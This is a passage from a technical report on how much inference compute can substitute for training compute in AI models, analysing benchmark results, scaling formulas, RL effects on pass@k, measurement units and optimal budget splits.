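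Only Astra got larger budgets. It solved five of the 68 problems over all its attempts, which cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The three additional solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 per successful attempt, so a higher limit helped. On 56 of the unsolved problems, 172 completed attempts produced no solutions. Because the budgets and set-up varied along the way, these results don't show how success changes with compute. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest measuring that systematically.

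Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of its problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from any source. Many of these solutions were in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Existing methods could therefore solve some of the problems that all five models had failed to solve at $300. Because those solutions were produced outside the benchmark and its fixed budget, they do not show whether more training or more inference was responsible.

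## Whether stronger models gain more from extra inference

GPT-6 Astra did better than four other models at one inference budget, but that does not show whether it would gain more than they would from a larger budget. The gain from one more order of magnitude of inference compute may rise or fall as training compute rises, and if it does, the exchange rate between the two also changes.

For example, suppose a model scores 50% at some inference budget and gains 20 points per OOM, while a model with a tenth of the training compute scores 30% at the same budget. The inference compute that the weaker model needs to catch up depends on its own gain per OOM:

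| Weaker model's gain per OOM | Extra inference to reach 50% | Extra inference to match the stronger model at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 OOM | 3 OOM |
| 20 points | 1 OOM | 1 OOM |
| 30 points | 0.7 OOM | 0.3 OOM |

The last column counts only what the weaker model uses beyond the stronger one. The rate is the same at both scores only in the middle row.

The simplest formula that allows for this has one term containing both kinds of compute:

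performance = a · log C + b · log M + c · log C · log M + constant

Let C be training compute and M be inference compute per answer. A tenfold increase in inference compute adds b + c · log C to performance, so stronger models gain more from it if c is positive and less if c is negative. A tenfold increase in training compute adds a + c · log M, with the same c. Stronger models therefore gain more from extra inference only if training also helps more when inference is plentiful, and an experiment can test for both effects by measuring either one.

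If a formula adds a training term to a separate inference term, the gain from a given increase in inference compute is the same at every level of training compute, even if both terms are nonlinear. In Villalobos and Atkinson's AlphaCode formula, the gain depends on training compute, which sets the slope of the inference curve.

### An S-curve that gives both answers

There are good arguments on each side. A weaker model has more room to improve, especially on an easy benchmark where a stronger one may already score close to 100%. On hard problems, the stronger model has an advantage because its success rate is not negligible. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will probably solve a problem within 100 attempts, while one that succeeds 0.01% of the time has only a 1% chance. A stronger model may also be better at correcting its own mistakes and able to reason usefully for longer.

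*From Approximation to Emergence* combines these arguments. With extra inference, a model that is too weak mostly repeats its failures, a moderately skilled one improves a lot, and a highly skilled one has little room to improve.

A single S-curve produces all of these cases. Suppose that each OOM of training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4, and each OOM of inference compute does the same. The stronger model in the table has ten times the training compute of the weaker one, and both get ten times more inference:

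| Weaker model's score | Its gain | Stronger model's score | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% → 7.5% | 5.5 points | 7.5% → 24.6% | 17.1 points |
| 20% → 50% | 30 points | 50% → 80% | 30 points |
| 50% → 80% | 30 points | 80% → 94.1% | 14.1 points |
| 80% → 94.1% | 14.1 points | 94.1% → 98.5% | 4.3 points |

The stronger model gains three times as many points as the weaker one in the first row and less than a third as many in the last. Yet the exchange rate is 1 in every row, because the weaker model with ten times the inference always matches the stronger model's original score. A difference in points gained therefore does not by itself show that the exchange rate changes. Here, the difference disappears when gains are measured in log-odds. An interaction between model strength and inference affects the exchange rate only if no such change of scale removes it.

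### Two gpt-oss models

In MIRI's study of inference scaling, Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute. It has 117 billion parameters and the smaller model has 21 billion, but the numbers active per token are much closer, at 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion.

The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, its score also rose 5.15 times as steeply with added tokens as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in conversations that require using tools, the smaller model's score rose more steeply. The larger model's gain from added tokens, relative to the smaller model's, tended to be greater on benchmarks that Epoch AI's difficulty index ranks as harder, though the correspondence was not exact.

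A shared S-curve would give this pattern, since both models start low on hard benchmarks. But the slope of a logistic S-curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score, so a ratio of 5.15 would require the larger model to score more than five times as high as the smaller one. Unless the smaller model scored very low on SciCode, something else contributed, such as a real interaction or noise.

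The data can't separate these explanations. The chart's caption mentions low, medium and high reasoning effort, but according to the description of the method, Ruiloba Portilla calculated each slope from the low and high settings only. Two data points can't show whether a curve is flattening. A ratio of slopes is also very sensitive to error when the smaller slope is close to zero. If the slopes were 10.3 and 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a one-point error in the smaller slope would change the ratio from 5.15 to either 3.4 or 10.3.

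Ruiloba Portilla finds that larger models gain more per token on harder tasks. This implies that inference is a worse substitute for training on those tasks, because smaller models gain less from each token and need more extra inference to catch up. He concludes the opposite, that inference substitutes for training most effectively on harder tasks.

### Different sizes within one family

*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) tested nine inference methods on 13 models that answer questions about images, and concluded that small models benefit most. Earlier work on language models had found little or no benefit below 10 billion parameters.

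The table shows part of their results for the Qwen3-VL family on WeMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, and LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning. The models first answered directly, then with a chain of thought, then by majority vote over several chains. The vote took seven to nine times as long as a single chain.

| Model | WeMath: direct | One chain | Vote | LogicVista: direct | One chain | Vote |
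|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 35.5 | 55.9 | 64.3 | 32.6 | 38.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B | 58.2 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 63.0 |
| 8B | 57.8 | 74.4 | 76.9 | 40.6 | 55.1 | 61.6 |
| 32B | 66.0 | 79.4 | 80.4 | 44.4 | 66.5 | 68.8 |

On WeMath, switching from a direct answer to a vote added 29 points for the 2B model and 14 for the 32B model. On LogicVista, it added 14 points for the 2B model and 24 for the 32B model. The older Qwen2.5-VL models show the same pattern. On WeMath, the 7B model gained 11 points and the 72B model gained 2, while on LogicVista the 7B model gained 2 and the 72B model gained 11. The claim that small models benefit most therefore holds on WeMath but not on LogicVista.

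A shared S-curve can't explain this, because the difference remains when gains are measured in odds. On WeMath, the full change multiplied the 2B model's odds of a correct answer by 3.3 and the 32B model's by 2.1. On LogicVista, the factors were 1.8 and 2.8.

On LogicVista, the harder of the two benchmarks, writing out the reasoning added 22 points for the 32B model and 5 for the 2B model. Voting over repeated attempts then added 2 points for the 32B model and 9 for the 2B model. Voting also helped the 2B model more on WeMath. A plausible reason is that small models make more random slips, which a vote can correct.

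The results give little support to the argument from self-correction. When Sammani and colleagues asked the models to refine a chain of thought, the 2B and 32B models' scores rose by about one point or less on either benchmark. The researchers also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so they could not test whether larger models can reason usefully for longer.

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested this in their Qwen3 experiments and found that only the 14B and 32B models benefited from chains longer than 10,000 tokens. This threshold depends on counting memory access as well as arithmetic. It also reflects the best use of a budget, so a small model's accuracy could still have been rising beyond it. Boizard and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models to reason, which lowered their smallest model's score on general multiple-choice questions and raised their largest model's.

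### Pretraining and the number of samples

Repeated sampling allows a finer measurement, because k can vary over several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, approached the interaction from the training side. They used checkpoints of eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which cover about 5 OOM of pretraining compute. For each k up to 10,000, they fitted

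−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ · C^(−α)

where E₀, C₀ and α can all differ from one k to the next. On 128 GSM8K problems, α rose from 0.121 with one sample to 0.375 with 10,000. Ten times more pretraining therefore removes 24% of the reducible term at one sample and 58% at 10,000. On MATH, which is harder, α rose to about 0.58. Because the interaction is symmetric, this suggests that stronger models gain more from sampling, at least when performance means the negative log of the pass rate.

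Some of the rise in α would occur even if the exchange rate stayed the same. If extra pretraining acted exactly like extra samples, α would still generally increase with k, for the same reason that the slopes Krajewski and colleagues measured get steeper as pass rates rise. The fitted constants also describe these models better than they describe the task. For GSM8K, E₀ is about 2 at one sample, which would cap accuracy at 14% however much pretraining a model had, far below what later models score. E₀ falls to zero by about 100 samples.

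The scaling law in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* seems to give the opposite result. Roberts and colleagues tried an additive version, with no interaction between training and inference, and one that lets training change the distribution of success rates across problems, and so the whole pass@k curve. When they fitted both to ordinary models and used them to predict overtrained ones, the additive version had an average relative error of 2.8% and the other 8.4%.

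That is weak evidence against an interaction. The additive version models loss and the other version models accuracy, so their errors are probably not comparable. The test also used a fixed inference budget, which allowed about 200 samples from a model with 5 million parameters but only one from a model with 901 million. No model was therefore both large and heavily sampled, the combination where an interaction would be easiest to see.

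If the loss is the negative log of the pass rate, even the additive version of this formula, which has no interaction term, implies that stronger models gain more percentage points from extra samples. Terms that add in the loss multiply in the pass rate, so a model with twice the pass rate gains twice as many points from the same increase in samples.

### Models trained with reinforcement learning

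RL can make a model perform better with one sample while reducing how much it gains from drawing many. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL on problems whose answers a program could check. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, and the code and visual reasoning experiments used other models.

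The RL-trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. With 32B models on the Minerva problem set, the base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. During one training run, single-sample accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples, fell.

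Such a crossing is stronger evidence of an interaction than unequal gains alone. The RL-trained model starts ahead and finishes behind, so it gains less from sampling on any scale that preserves the order of scores, including log-odds. At one sample, RL training replaces several extra samples from the base model, provided a verifier can pick out the correct answer. Where the curves meet, it replaces none, and beyond that point skipping RL would give a higher pass@k.

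Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read each model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the RL-trained model. The lower diversity of the RL-trained model's outputs explains only part of it. When the researchers raised that model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly but still performed worse than the base model.

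The proposed mechanism is that RL shifts probability towards solutions the model already produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, the model has no success to learn from. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that concentrating probability helps on easy problems, but problems at the edge of a model's ability need varied attempts.

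Later replies dispute how far this limits RL. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that RL made some previously unsolved problems solvable within 256 attempts. As training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains, so a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, presumably because some later attempts at those problems succeeded.

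Changing the training objective can also help. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced MaxRL, a method that raised pass@k above the base model's in most of the settings tested, even at very large k. In one comparison, three versions of Qwen3-4B each made 4,096 attempts at each of 30 problems from AIME 2025. The MaxRL version solved three problems that neither the base model nor a version trained with GRPO solved. It produced only 15 correct answers to those three, an average of five per problem. A base model with a quarter of that success rate would fail all 4,096 attempts at a given problem about 29% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the base model was unable to solve them.

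*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes solving a problem more reliably from solving one that the base model could not solve with unlimited samples. No finite experiment could prove the second, and Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would contain a correct solution after enough attempts. For the exchange rate, it is enough to know whether the base model can match the result within a feasible number of samples.

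*CoScale-RL* (2026) cites work claiming that longer RL training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. In contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a result it calls "decisive". If the test had 30 problems, as AIME does, the decline in pass@64 was one problem, from 20 solved to 19.

The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varied pretraining and RL together. RL raised pass@1 at every model size examined. It also raised pass@16 for the smallest, 20-million-parameter model, but for larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and more pretraining often improved it more than the same compute spent on RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could make correct moves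 that had been almost absent more likely, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

### Conditions that decide the answer

How much a model gains from extra inference depends as much on the source of its strength as on the amount of training compute. Extra pretraining tends to raise the success rate on problems a model rarely solves, which makes further samples more productive. Ordinary RL makes the model's first answer more like the best of several, which removes some of the gain from sampling. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, need not have this effect. When Yue and colleagues tested a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it had a higher pass@k than its base model throughout the range they measured.

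Among models that differ mainly in pretraining, whether the stronger one gains more from extra inference depends on the difficulty of the problems. It should gain more points on problems the weaker model rarely solves, such as those in the hardest of Snell and colleagues' difficulty bins, and fewer on problems where its accuracy is already close to the maximum. The form of inference can reverse this pattern, as the LogicVista results show. The method of choosing an answer can too, because extra samples do little for a strong model if the judge can't recognise its rare correct answers.

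For large cuts in training compute, it is safer to assume that the exchange rate on hard tasks worsens as the cut grows. The evidence is stronger for cuts in pretraining than for cuts in RL, where a base model with a reliable verifier and enough samples may perform as well as one trained with RL.

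## How metrics and units change the measured rate

Published exchange rates range from about 0.5 for the o1 charts to more than 2 for some comparisons of early and late checkpoints. Part of that spread would remain even if researchers had all studied the same system, because they score answers and count compute differently.

### Relabelling a score

In the S-curve example of the previous section, gains in accuracy varied widely while the exchange rate stayed at 1. To see why, suppose performance P depends on training compute C and inference compute M, and let g be any function that always increases, such as the one that turns accuracy into log-odds. Two pairs of budgets have equal g(P) exactly when they have equal P, so switching from P to g(P) relabels the iso-performance curves without changing their shape. The exchange rate comes from the slope of those curves, so it stays the same.

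Calculus gives the same result. By the chain rule, replacing P with g(P) multiplies the gain from each kind of compute by g′(P), which cancels:

rate = [g′(P) · ∂P/∂log C] / [g′(P) · ∂P/∂log M] = (∂P/∂log C) / (∂P/∂log M)

A researcher who finds two pairs of budgets with the same score therefore doesn't need to choose between accuracy and log-odds. The choice matters when the researcher estimates the training and inference slopes separately and divides one by the other, because g′(P) cancels only if both slopes are measured at the same P.

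### Slopes taken at different scores

Suppose that in one experiment ten times the training compute raises accuracy from 50% to 59%, and in another ten times the inference compute raises it from 90% to 99%. Both gains are 9 percentage points, but they differ on other scales. The table adds a gain from 1% to 10% for comparison, uses natural logarithms, and gives the Elo difference that would produce the same change in odds:

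| Accuracy | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Equivalent Elo | Fall in −log accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 10% | 9 | 2.40 | 417 | 2.30 |
| 50% → 59% | 9 | 0.36 | 63 | 0.17 |
| 90% → 99% | 9 | 2.40 | 417 | 0.10 |

Dividing the training gain by the inference gain gives a rate of 1 when the gains are measured in accuracy, 0.15 in log-odds or Elo, and 1.7 in −log accuracy. None of these is the system's exchange rate, which the data don't determine because they contain no training slope at 90% accuracy and no inference slope at 50%.

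This problem mostly doesn't affect the o1 charts because both accuracy ranges centre on about 50%. Ord's readings give a rate between 0.49 and 0.55 on all of these scales. Measuring both slopes from one starting point also reduces the problem. MIRI did this in its gpt-oss analysis with a grid of two model sizes and two effort levels. Some error still remains if one step raises the score much more than the other.

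### What each scale stretches

Accuracy gives every percentage point equal weight. Log-odds stretch both ends of the scale, so a gain from 98% to 99% counts for much more than a gain from 50% to 51%. Elo is also a log-odds scale, with about 174 points per unit, but it measures the odds of beating an opponent rather than the odds of answering correctly. It therefore has no fixed maximum unless perfect play is known, as it is in Hex.

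The −log pass@k scale magnifies differences only among low pass rates. Doubling the pass rate from 1% to 2% lowers −log pass@k by 0.69, as does doubling it from 10% to 20%. When the pass rate is near 100%, −log pass@k almost equals the failure rate, so researchers can fit the same power laws to either quantity when k is large.

Results on three-digit addition show how much the scale can change the apparent trend. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of sums right. These are old models, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on their age:

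| Step | Points per OOM of parameters | Log-odds per OOM | Fall in −log accuracy per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B to 13B | 21 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 13B to 175B | 64 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The rate of progress triples when measured in percentage points but roughly halves when measured in log-odds. A researcher who compared the training slope from the second step with an inference slope from a model scoring 5% could get almost any exchange rate by choosing the scale.

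Researchers have debated such jumps under the name "emergent abilities". As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that many of them come from all-or-nothing scoring, since the probability a model gives to each correct token improves smoothly. If the smooth measure only rescales the all-or-nothing one, the dispute does not affect the exchange rate, because the jump appears along both the training and test-time compute axes and cancels.

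Smooth metrics often measure something different from the metrics they replace. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticizes the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's stated probabilities, so lower is better. On four-option questions with correct answers spread evenly across the options, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, although neither can tell right options from wrong ones. Some of the improvement in Brier score from training may therefore come from the model becoming more cautious, which extra sampling at test time would not need to match. Some jumps also remain under metrics that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks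 where this happened.

### Ceilings and the straight middle

A logistic S-curve has a slope proportional to p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, so it is steepest at 50%, a point also made in Forethought's essay on inference charts. The slope is still 64% of its maximum at accuracies of 20% and 80%, but only 19% of it at 95%. A few noisy points between 20% and 80% therefore look like a straight line. Extending the o1 inference line from 80% by one more order of magnitude of compute would give an accuracy of 110%, while the S-curve gives 94%.

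This bend does not by itself change the exchange rate. If both kinds of compute feed into one S-curve, the rate stays constant even just below the ceiling, whether or not that ceiling is under 100%. But if training and inference each have their own S-curve, as in the formula fitted to Hex, the rate changes wherever one flattens before the other. A ceiling under 100% does limit how much of the curve log-odds can straighten. For example, if a tenth of the answer key is wrong and models get no credit on those questions, the log-odds can't pass 2.2.

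The formula that Caballero and colleagues proposed has a constant for the limit of performance, but it describes one kind of compute at a time. Fitting it to training and then to inference gives two limits without showing whether they are the same, so separate fits can't settle which case applies. Settling that requires matched scores near the ceiling, where a small error in accuracy corresponds to a larger error in compute. If an OOM of inference multiplies the odds by 4, an error of one percentage point is worth about 0.03 OOM at an accuracy of 50% and 0.5 OOM at 98%.

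The measured exchange rate is also unreliable near a benchmark's floor, because when neither kind of compute changes the score, the ratio of the two slopes is just noise. On GPQA Diamond, for example, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP barely beat random guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format.

### Averages over problems

Relabelling the final score doesn't change the measured rate, but changing each problem's score before averaging can, because it gives the problems different weights.

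Take a benchmark of two problems, which a model solves with probabilities of 50% and 1%. Suppose that extra training raises log p on the hard problem five times as fast as on the easy one, with slopes of 1.0 and 0.2 per OOM, while longer reasoning raises it by 0.5 per OOM on both:

| Benchmark score | Training slope | Inference slope | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.11 | 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.255 | 0.43 |
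| Average of −log accuracy | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.2 |

The slopes leave out constants that cancel. Both rows use the same model, problems and compute. The rates differ because average accuracy depends almost entirely on the easy problem, while the average logarithm weights the two problems equally. Each rate is correct for its own metric, and adding or removing hard problems also changes both.

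*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* uses both kinds of average. Its loss formula describes the average of −log pass@k over problems, and its accuracy formula describes the average of pass@k itself. Under both formulas, the optimal models are much smaller and more heavily overtrained than under the Chinchilla law, and the difference is larger with the accuracy formula.

Switching from pass@1 to pass@k can reverse the order of two models on a benchmark, even though pass@k on a single problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which always increases with p, the chance that one sample is correct. If model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, it scores 50% at any k. If model B has a 30% chance on every problem, it scores 30% with one sample and almost 100% with 100. Rescaling pass@1 with an increasing function would keep the models in the same order, so pass@100 is not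 such a rescaling, and the two metrics have different iso-performance curves.

For the same reason, average accuracy alone doesn't determine a benchmark's pass@k. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average accuracy is 50%. Putting 50% into the pass@k formula predicts a pass@10 of 99.9%, but the true value is 83%. Roberts and colleagues' accuracy formula avoids this overestimate by fitting the distribution of success rates across problems.

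*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves that −log pass@k follows a power law at large k only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates across problems has a power-law tail of very hard problems. If a developer removes every problem that a model solves less than 1% of the time, the failure rate falls at least exponentially with the number of samples, to below 0.005% by 1,000 samples. An exponent measured on the full benchmark then no longer applies.

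### From tokens to FLOP

Many studies of commercial models count tokens because developers don't publish parameter counts. Converting their rates to FLOP means allowing for the smaller model's lower compute per token. Let the number of parameters fall by ν OOM for each OOM cut from training compute. Then

rate in FLOP = rate in tokens − ν

When parameters grow as the square root of training compute (ν = 0.5), the rate of 1.16 from MIRI's GPQA token counts falls to 0.66 if test-time compute is measured instead of tokens. A smaller model trained with a tenth of the compute therefore needs about 14 times as many tokens but only 4.6 times as much test-time compute.

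The correction depends on how the developer saves the training compute. The table applies it to the same 1.16 in four cases:

| Way of cutting training compute | ν | Rate in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fewer training tokens | 0 | 1.16 |
| From gpt-oss-120b to gpt-oss-20b | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Parameters and data cut equally | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Fewer parameters, same data | 1 | 0.16 |

The gpt-oss models depart from the square-root rule because they are sparse, and the larger one uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token as the smaller one. If we counted all the parameters, including those not used for a given token, ν would be 0.78 and the rate would be 0.38.

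Overtraining also breaks the rule. MIRI's study found that models have been shrinking relative to their Chinchilla-optimal size, by a factor of about 0.58 a year. If the model with less training compute is also a year newer, the other model would have about 5.5 times as many parameters instead of 3.2, and a rate of 1.16 in tokens would become 0.42. If the model with less training compute is a year older, the rate would become 0.90. Comparing models with different release dates therefore requires their actual parameter counts.

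The amount of text in a token also varies. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) compares a model with 3.3 billion parameters and 4 bytes of text per token to one with 6.7 billion parameters and 8 bytes per token. The two had the same training budget and used similar compute per byte, and the smaller model scored higher on a test of everyday reasoning. For the same text, the smaller model would use twice as many tokens, or 0.3 OOM more, without using more compute.

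The same number of tokens can also take different amounts of compute, because the 2N estimate holds only at short context lengths, as Epoch AI notes. Ten answers of 1,000 tokens take less compute than one answer of 10,000 tokens.

### Memory and latency

FLOP leave out the time a chip spends fetching data. Sadhukhan and colleagues add it with a unit they call equivalent FLOP:

equivalent FLOP = arithmetic + I × memory access

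The quantity I is the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to fetch one unit of data. When memory access is counted, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as much work as the computation with the model's parameters once answers exceed about 4,000 tokens. This is why counting memory access favoured the 14B model over many samples from a smaller one.

Counting memory traffic can change an exchange rate considerably. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the stored data per token by a factor of only 1.18, so a smaller model saves little memory traffic. If fetching that data dominates inference, a tenfold cut in training compute under the square-root rule saves only 0.12 OOM of memory traffic per token. A rate of 1.16 in tokens then becomes 2 × 1.16 − 0.12, or 2.2, if the extra tokens lengthen one answer, because memory traffic grows with the square of the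 answer's length. The rate becomes 1.16 − 0.12, or 1.04, if the extra tokens go into more answers of the same length. Real systems fall between these limits and the 0.66 found by counting only FLOP, because memory traffic does not dominate when answers are short.

Measuring latency, the time a user waits, instead of tokens can change which method looks more efficient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on MATH-500. Longer reasoning and a majority vote over parallel answers both reached about 83% accuracy. Longer reasoning used a ninth as many tokens, but the vote was 1.6 times faster. When few requests run at once, the chip spends most of each step reading the model's parameters, and it can use one reading to extend many answers. Going from 1 answer to 16 raised accuracy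 by nearly 10 points with almost no extra delay.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had no training in long reasoning, parallel answers were better on both counts.

An exchange rate can be negative when it is measured in latency. Suppose cutting training compute tenfold shrinks the model by a factor of 3.2, and sampling 14 answers in parallel restores its score. The smaller model takes about a third as long per step, and the answers run at the same time, so the user waits less. The rate is −0.5 in latency and 0.66 in FLOP. The latency advantage disappears on a busy server, where other users' requests already fill the chip.

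Hardware settings also change the measured rate. In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with answers of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Splitting a 14B model across four GPUs made it only 1.7 times faster on average, so each token used about 2.4 times as much GPU time. Splitting the 1.5B models made them slower. Zhao and colleagues also report that accuracy flattened as answers took longer, whereas earlier work had found it linear in tokens. The choice of axis may explain part of the difference, since a gain that is steady for each tenfold increase in tokens flattens when plotted against time on a linear scale. Their results are preliminary and cover one benchmark.

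### Price

Price is public and matters most to a buyer, but it includes the seller's margin and changes quickly. Epoch AI argues that the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls so fast that the burden of inference is shorter-lived than it looks.

MIRI's study tracked the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, with the cheapest model above a given score. That cost fell by a median factor of 73 a year, or 1.9 OOM. Over six months the fall is 0.9 OOM, which is close to the size of many exchange rates. The estimate is fragile. Weighting each score level by the precision of its trend gave a factor of 32,000 a year, and leaving out one level reduced that to 27.

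A researcher can't correct old prices by dividing them by 73, because the fall in prices comes partly from better-trained models replacing older ones. Dividing by 73 would count that improvement in training as cheaper inference. Comparing models using prices from the same day removes the effect of dates, but not the effect of differences in profit margin.

### What counts as training compute

The training side of the rate needs a definition as well, since tenfold more RL compute raised total training compute by only about 9% in Ord's illustration. Let f be the share of RL in the total. A 1% increase in RL compute then raises the total by f%, so for small changes

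rate per OOM of total training compute = rate per OOM of RL compute / f

According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, a 2025 report on work by Epoch AI, reasoning training typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP at the time. With pretraining at about 10²⁵ FLOP, f was between 1% and 9%. The o1 rate of 0.5 per OOM of RL compute would correspond to 50 per OOM of total compute at f = 1% and 5.5 at f = 9%, falling to 1 once RL compute equals pretraining compute. RL compute was then growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, so a rate based on total compute could have gone out of date within one model generation.

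Some improvements barely increase total training compute. Epoch AI points out that o1 improved on GPT-4o without much more training compute. A chart of score against total training compute would show an almost vertical step between the two models, and its slope would reflect the effect of a new training method rather than the value of compute.

When the difference is small, the choice of unit can determine whether a method makes training more efficient. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) studied models that pass their data through some layers more than once. To match a looped model trained on 5 billion tokens, an otherwise similar model without the loop needed 1.18 times as many tokens. The loop increased training compute by a factor of 1.16 in FLOP, 1.19 in measured time and 1.25 in layers. It therefore slightly reduced the FLOP needed to reach the same performance but slightly increased the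 training time, before counting the extra compute for every answer.

When a source states the rate in the inverse direction, averaging before converting it also gives a different result from averaging after. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* equates one OOM of inference with 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining, which is a rate of 1 to 2 in this report. The midpoint of 0.5 and 1 is 0.75, whose inverse is 1.33, while the midpoint of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

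### What a study should report

The most useful thing a study can publish is its full grid of scores, with every model run at several overlapping inference budgets. Readers can then match scores themselves and recompute the rate in another metric or unit. Alongside the grid, they need:

- the direction of the rate, the score at which it applies, and whether it is marginal or an average over a stated span
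- the set of problems, the method of averaging, and the scores that represent guessing and the ceiling
- the number of answers per problem, how the system chose among them, and the compute used by any verifier
- prompt and answer lengths in tokens, the tokenizer, and the parameters active per token
- separate figures for pretraining, RL and any teacher model, with the parameters and training tokens of each model
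- the chip, the number of chips and the number of simultaneous requests if the unit is time, or the date and price list if it is money
- an error range for the rate itself, because small errors in a shallow inference slope can change it severalfold

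## Dividing a compute budget between training and inference

A developer who knows the exchange rate can work out how to divide a compute budget. Suppose the target performance is fixed and the developer wants to reach it with the least compute in total. Let T be training compute and I the inference compute for all the answers the model will ever give. With a constant exchange rate x, performance stays the same as long as

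I = K · T^(−x)

where K depends on the target and on the number of answers. The total is T + K · T^(−x). Its derivative with respect to T is 1 − x · I/T, which is zero when

T = x · I

This is a minimum because the total grows without limit as T approaches zero or infinity. Training should therefore get x times as much compute as inference, which is x/(1 + x) of the total.

The same result follows without calculus. Increasing training compute by 1% adds 1% of T to the total and saves about x% of I, so it lowers the total until these two amounts are equal. If performance rises by a points per OOM of training compute and b points per OOM of inference compute, x is a/b, and the best split of the budget between training and inference is a to b.

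The table gives the best split at several rates. Jones's Hex rate is 1.18, and MIRI's study gives 1.4 for GPQA Diamond. The last column shows how much more compute an equal split needs to reach the same performance.

| Exchange rate | Training share | Extra compute with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 6% |
| 1.18 | 54% | 0.3% |
| 1.4 | 58% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 67% | 6% |
| 6 | 86% | 33% |

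An error in the rate therefore does little harm. If the true rate is between 0.5 and 2, a developer who splits the budget equally because nobody has measured the rate wastes at most 6%.

The exchange rate has to be in the same unit as the compute budget, but MIRI's rate of 1.4 is measured in tokens. Correcting the rate to 1.16 and converting it to FLOP under the square-root rule gives 0.66, which lowers training's share of the budget from 58% to 40%.

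The number of answers affects the size of both budgets but not their shares. At a rate of 1.18, a developer who expects ten times as many answers should train with 2.9 times as much compute and use 3.5 times less on each answer. If that rate applied to GPT-3, its training run would have been the right size for about 760 million answers of 1,000 tokens.

### Epoch AI's parity argument

Epoch AI used this rule to explain why a year of inference at OpenAI and a training run used similar amounts of compute, when one could easily have used far more than the other. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training used about three times as much compute per token as inference.

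A large imbalance between training and inference wastes compute. At an exchange rate of 1, a laboratory that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) on training and 100 on inference could use 10 on each instead, reducing the total from 101 to 20 without users noticing a difference. The best split would be as lopsided as ten to one only if the rate were above 10 or below 0.1, and the estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson are far from both.

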